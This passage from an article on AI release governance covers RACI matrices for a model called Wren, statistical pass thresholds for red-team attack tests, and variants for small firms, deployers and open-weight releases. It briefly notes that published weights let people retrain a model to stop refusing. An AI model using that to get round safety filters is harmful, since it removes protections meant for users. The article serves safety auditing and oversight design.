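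| Conditions | (1) Wren refuses requests in other languages; the lead evaluator checks weekly. (2) The monitoring links accounts by 8 April; the safety head checks. (3) An engineer is on call day and night; the safety head checks the rota |
| Reopening | Expires on 23 June. The approval lapses earlier if a condition fails, a new attack defeats the filter, Wren gains new tools or the customer group changes |
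| Signature and notices | Helen Marsh, chief executive, 23 March, 16:20. The board committee, internal audit and the outside evaluator received the record at 17:00 |

The weakness of the second condition is that customers will use Wren for two weeks before the monitoring can link accounts. A more cautious chief executive would have waited until 8 April, and critics of the decision can use the record to argue this.

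### The same first result with the product manager in charge

Suppose the product manager had been accountable (A) for both test adequacy and the launch, and the committee had set a limit of 2% "on the 95% interval" without specifying a formula. If the lead evaluator reported 4 successes in 400, the product manager would have to decide whether the test was good enough with his launch three weeks away.

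He asks for the interval, and an analyst uses the textbook formula, as many analysts would, and gets an upper end of 1.98%. He approves the test as adequate. The safety head, who still judges the safeguards, receives the report, compares 1.98% with the limit and approves the safeguards. The chief executive uses the same report to accept the remaining risk, and the product manager launches Wren. The file contains three approvals, and nobody has lied or knowingly broken a rule.

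His choice not to ask for a larger test or a better formula changed the outcome. That choice isn't recorded, because a decision record lists the tests people ran and rarely mentions doubts they didn't pursue. Two later approvals offered no protection because both relied on a number he had already approved.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns against choosing thresholds after an evaluation to make a release policy look successful. Choosing the formula afterwards has the same effect and is harder to notice because the 2% limit stays the same.

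The larger test later suggested that Wren's true rate was below 2%, so the product manager would probably have launched an acceptable model three weeks early through luck and looked like a good judge of risk. The danger is that he would do the same with a worse model. The table shows how often safeguards with a true rate of 2.5%, above the limit, would pass a test of 400 attacks.

| What has to be at most 2% | Successes allowed | Chance that the unsafe model passes |
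|---|---|---|
| The observed rate | 8 | 33% |
| The upper end, textbook formula | 4 | 2.8% |
| The upper end, exact formula | 2 | 0.25% |

A product manager who looked only at the observed rate would therefore launch such a model about one time in three. Fixing the formula in advance removes much of this danger even if he keeps both As, but he could still decide that reworded attacks count as new. Moving the A for test adequacy to the head of evaluation addresses both problems.

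### Three adaptations

The full matrix suits a company that controls the model and has enough staff to fill the roles. In other cases, the accountable (A) role has to go to a different person or organization.

| Decision | Ten-person company | Firm deploying another company's model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set acceptance criteria | A director from outside the company | Board committee | Board committee |
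| Judge test adequacy | Outside evaluator, by contract | Head of evaluation, for the firm's own product | Head of evaluation, for the model without its filters |
| Judge safeguards | An engineer who did not build them | Safety head | Safety head, counting only what users cannot remove |
| Accept residual risk | Founder | Chief executive | Chief executive, and the board committee consents in its own row |
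| Decide go/no-go | Founder | Chief executive | Chief executive |
| Withdraw the model | Engineer on call | Safety head | Nobody can |

In a ten-person company, the founder is often the chief executive, product manager and safety head at once. Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards* that the US Government Accountability Office sets for federal agencies, managers with too few people to separate duties should design other controls to reduce the risk. For this company, the best substitute is a contract that stops the founder from launching until an outside evaluator has approved the tests. A few days of an expert's time is a significant expense for a company this small, so it could reserve the arrangement for releases that add a dangerous ability.

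When managers can't put a preventive control in place, GAO also advises them to strengthen and speed up the controls that detect problems. The founder could limit the release to 20 customers for the first week and have an engineer read the logs every day. The engineer needs written permission, given in advance, to switch the model off while the founder is asleep or on a plane.

**A firm deploying another company's model.** A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on a purchased model can't inspect how the supplier trained it. The supplier's tests are useful evidence but aren't enough. In comments on draft US guidance, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that a developer's risk assessments and safeguards may not apply to the products that others build. The bank's evaluators therefore have to attack the finished chatbot, with its instructions and access to customer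 accounts in place. The bank can consult the supplier under the contract but shouldn't make it accountable (A) for a risk to the bank's customers.

The British guidance from CDDO has a RACI chart for such services. A senior responsible owner is accountable for going live, the product owner does the work, and an assurance board is consulted. But the product owner is accountable for monitoring and incidents. They will often notice a fault first, but they also have a reason to keep the service running, so the head of safety is a better choice to be accountable for withdrawal.

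The bank also needs a new row for changes the supplier makes to the model. Under the guidance, a service by default pauses after such a change until the team has retested it. For the most critical services, the senior responsible owner must also sign off before the service resumes. The bank can follow this rule only if the contract obliges the supplier to announce changes or lets the bank stay on a fixed version. The bank should keep a simpler service ready to use during a pause.

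If the model's weights are published, anyone can run it without the filter, so the 2% limit is no longer meaningful. The evaluators have to test what the model can do without the filter, including after someone has retrained it to stop refusing, and the acceptance criterion should be based on those capabilities.

GAO notes that a control that detects problems is only as effective as the correction that follows. Northmere can correct very little once the weights are published, so it has to do nearly all its prevention before the release. The final row of the matrix therefore covers only stopping distribution of the files.

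Two people should have to agree to such a release. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* shows its double signature as two As in one row of its RACI chart, though one of the two people can impose an immediate restriction alone. Northmere instead gives the committee's consent a separate row. The company could also offer Wren through its online service for six months before releasing the weights. That would delay the benefits of open weights, such as letting a hospital run the model on its own computers, but it would reveal common faults while the company could still fix them.

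### A checklist for auditing a matrix

An auditor can work through these questions in a day or two with any release matrix, its decision records and the server logs.

1. Does every row have exactly one A, and could that person have refused?
2. Does anyone with a launch target hold the A for the criteria, the test adequacy or the safeguards?
3. What do the columns show? UConn's *The Benefits of RACI Charting* (2017) recommends reading a chart downwards as well as across. Too many As in one column may mean that duties are not properly separated, and a column with no empty cells may belong to someone who holds up everyone's work.
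4. Are there rows for internal use, for each new group of users, for changes by a supplier and for withdrawal?
5. Did somebody write down the limit, the formula and the number of permitted repeats before the first test?
6. Does the file contain every test, including the failures?
7. Does the interval come out the same when the auditor recomputes it from the raw counts?
8. What would show that a row had failed? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a column for this to its RACI chart. For evaluation, the signs include an overridden gate and a part of the system that nobody had evaluated by the release.
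9. For one past release, do the signatures match the chart, and do they predate the first use in the logs?
10. Does the person who can withdraw the model answer the phone at three in the morning, and can they do it?
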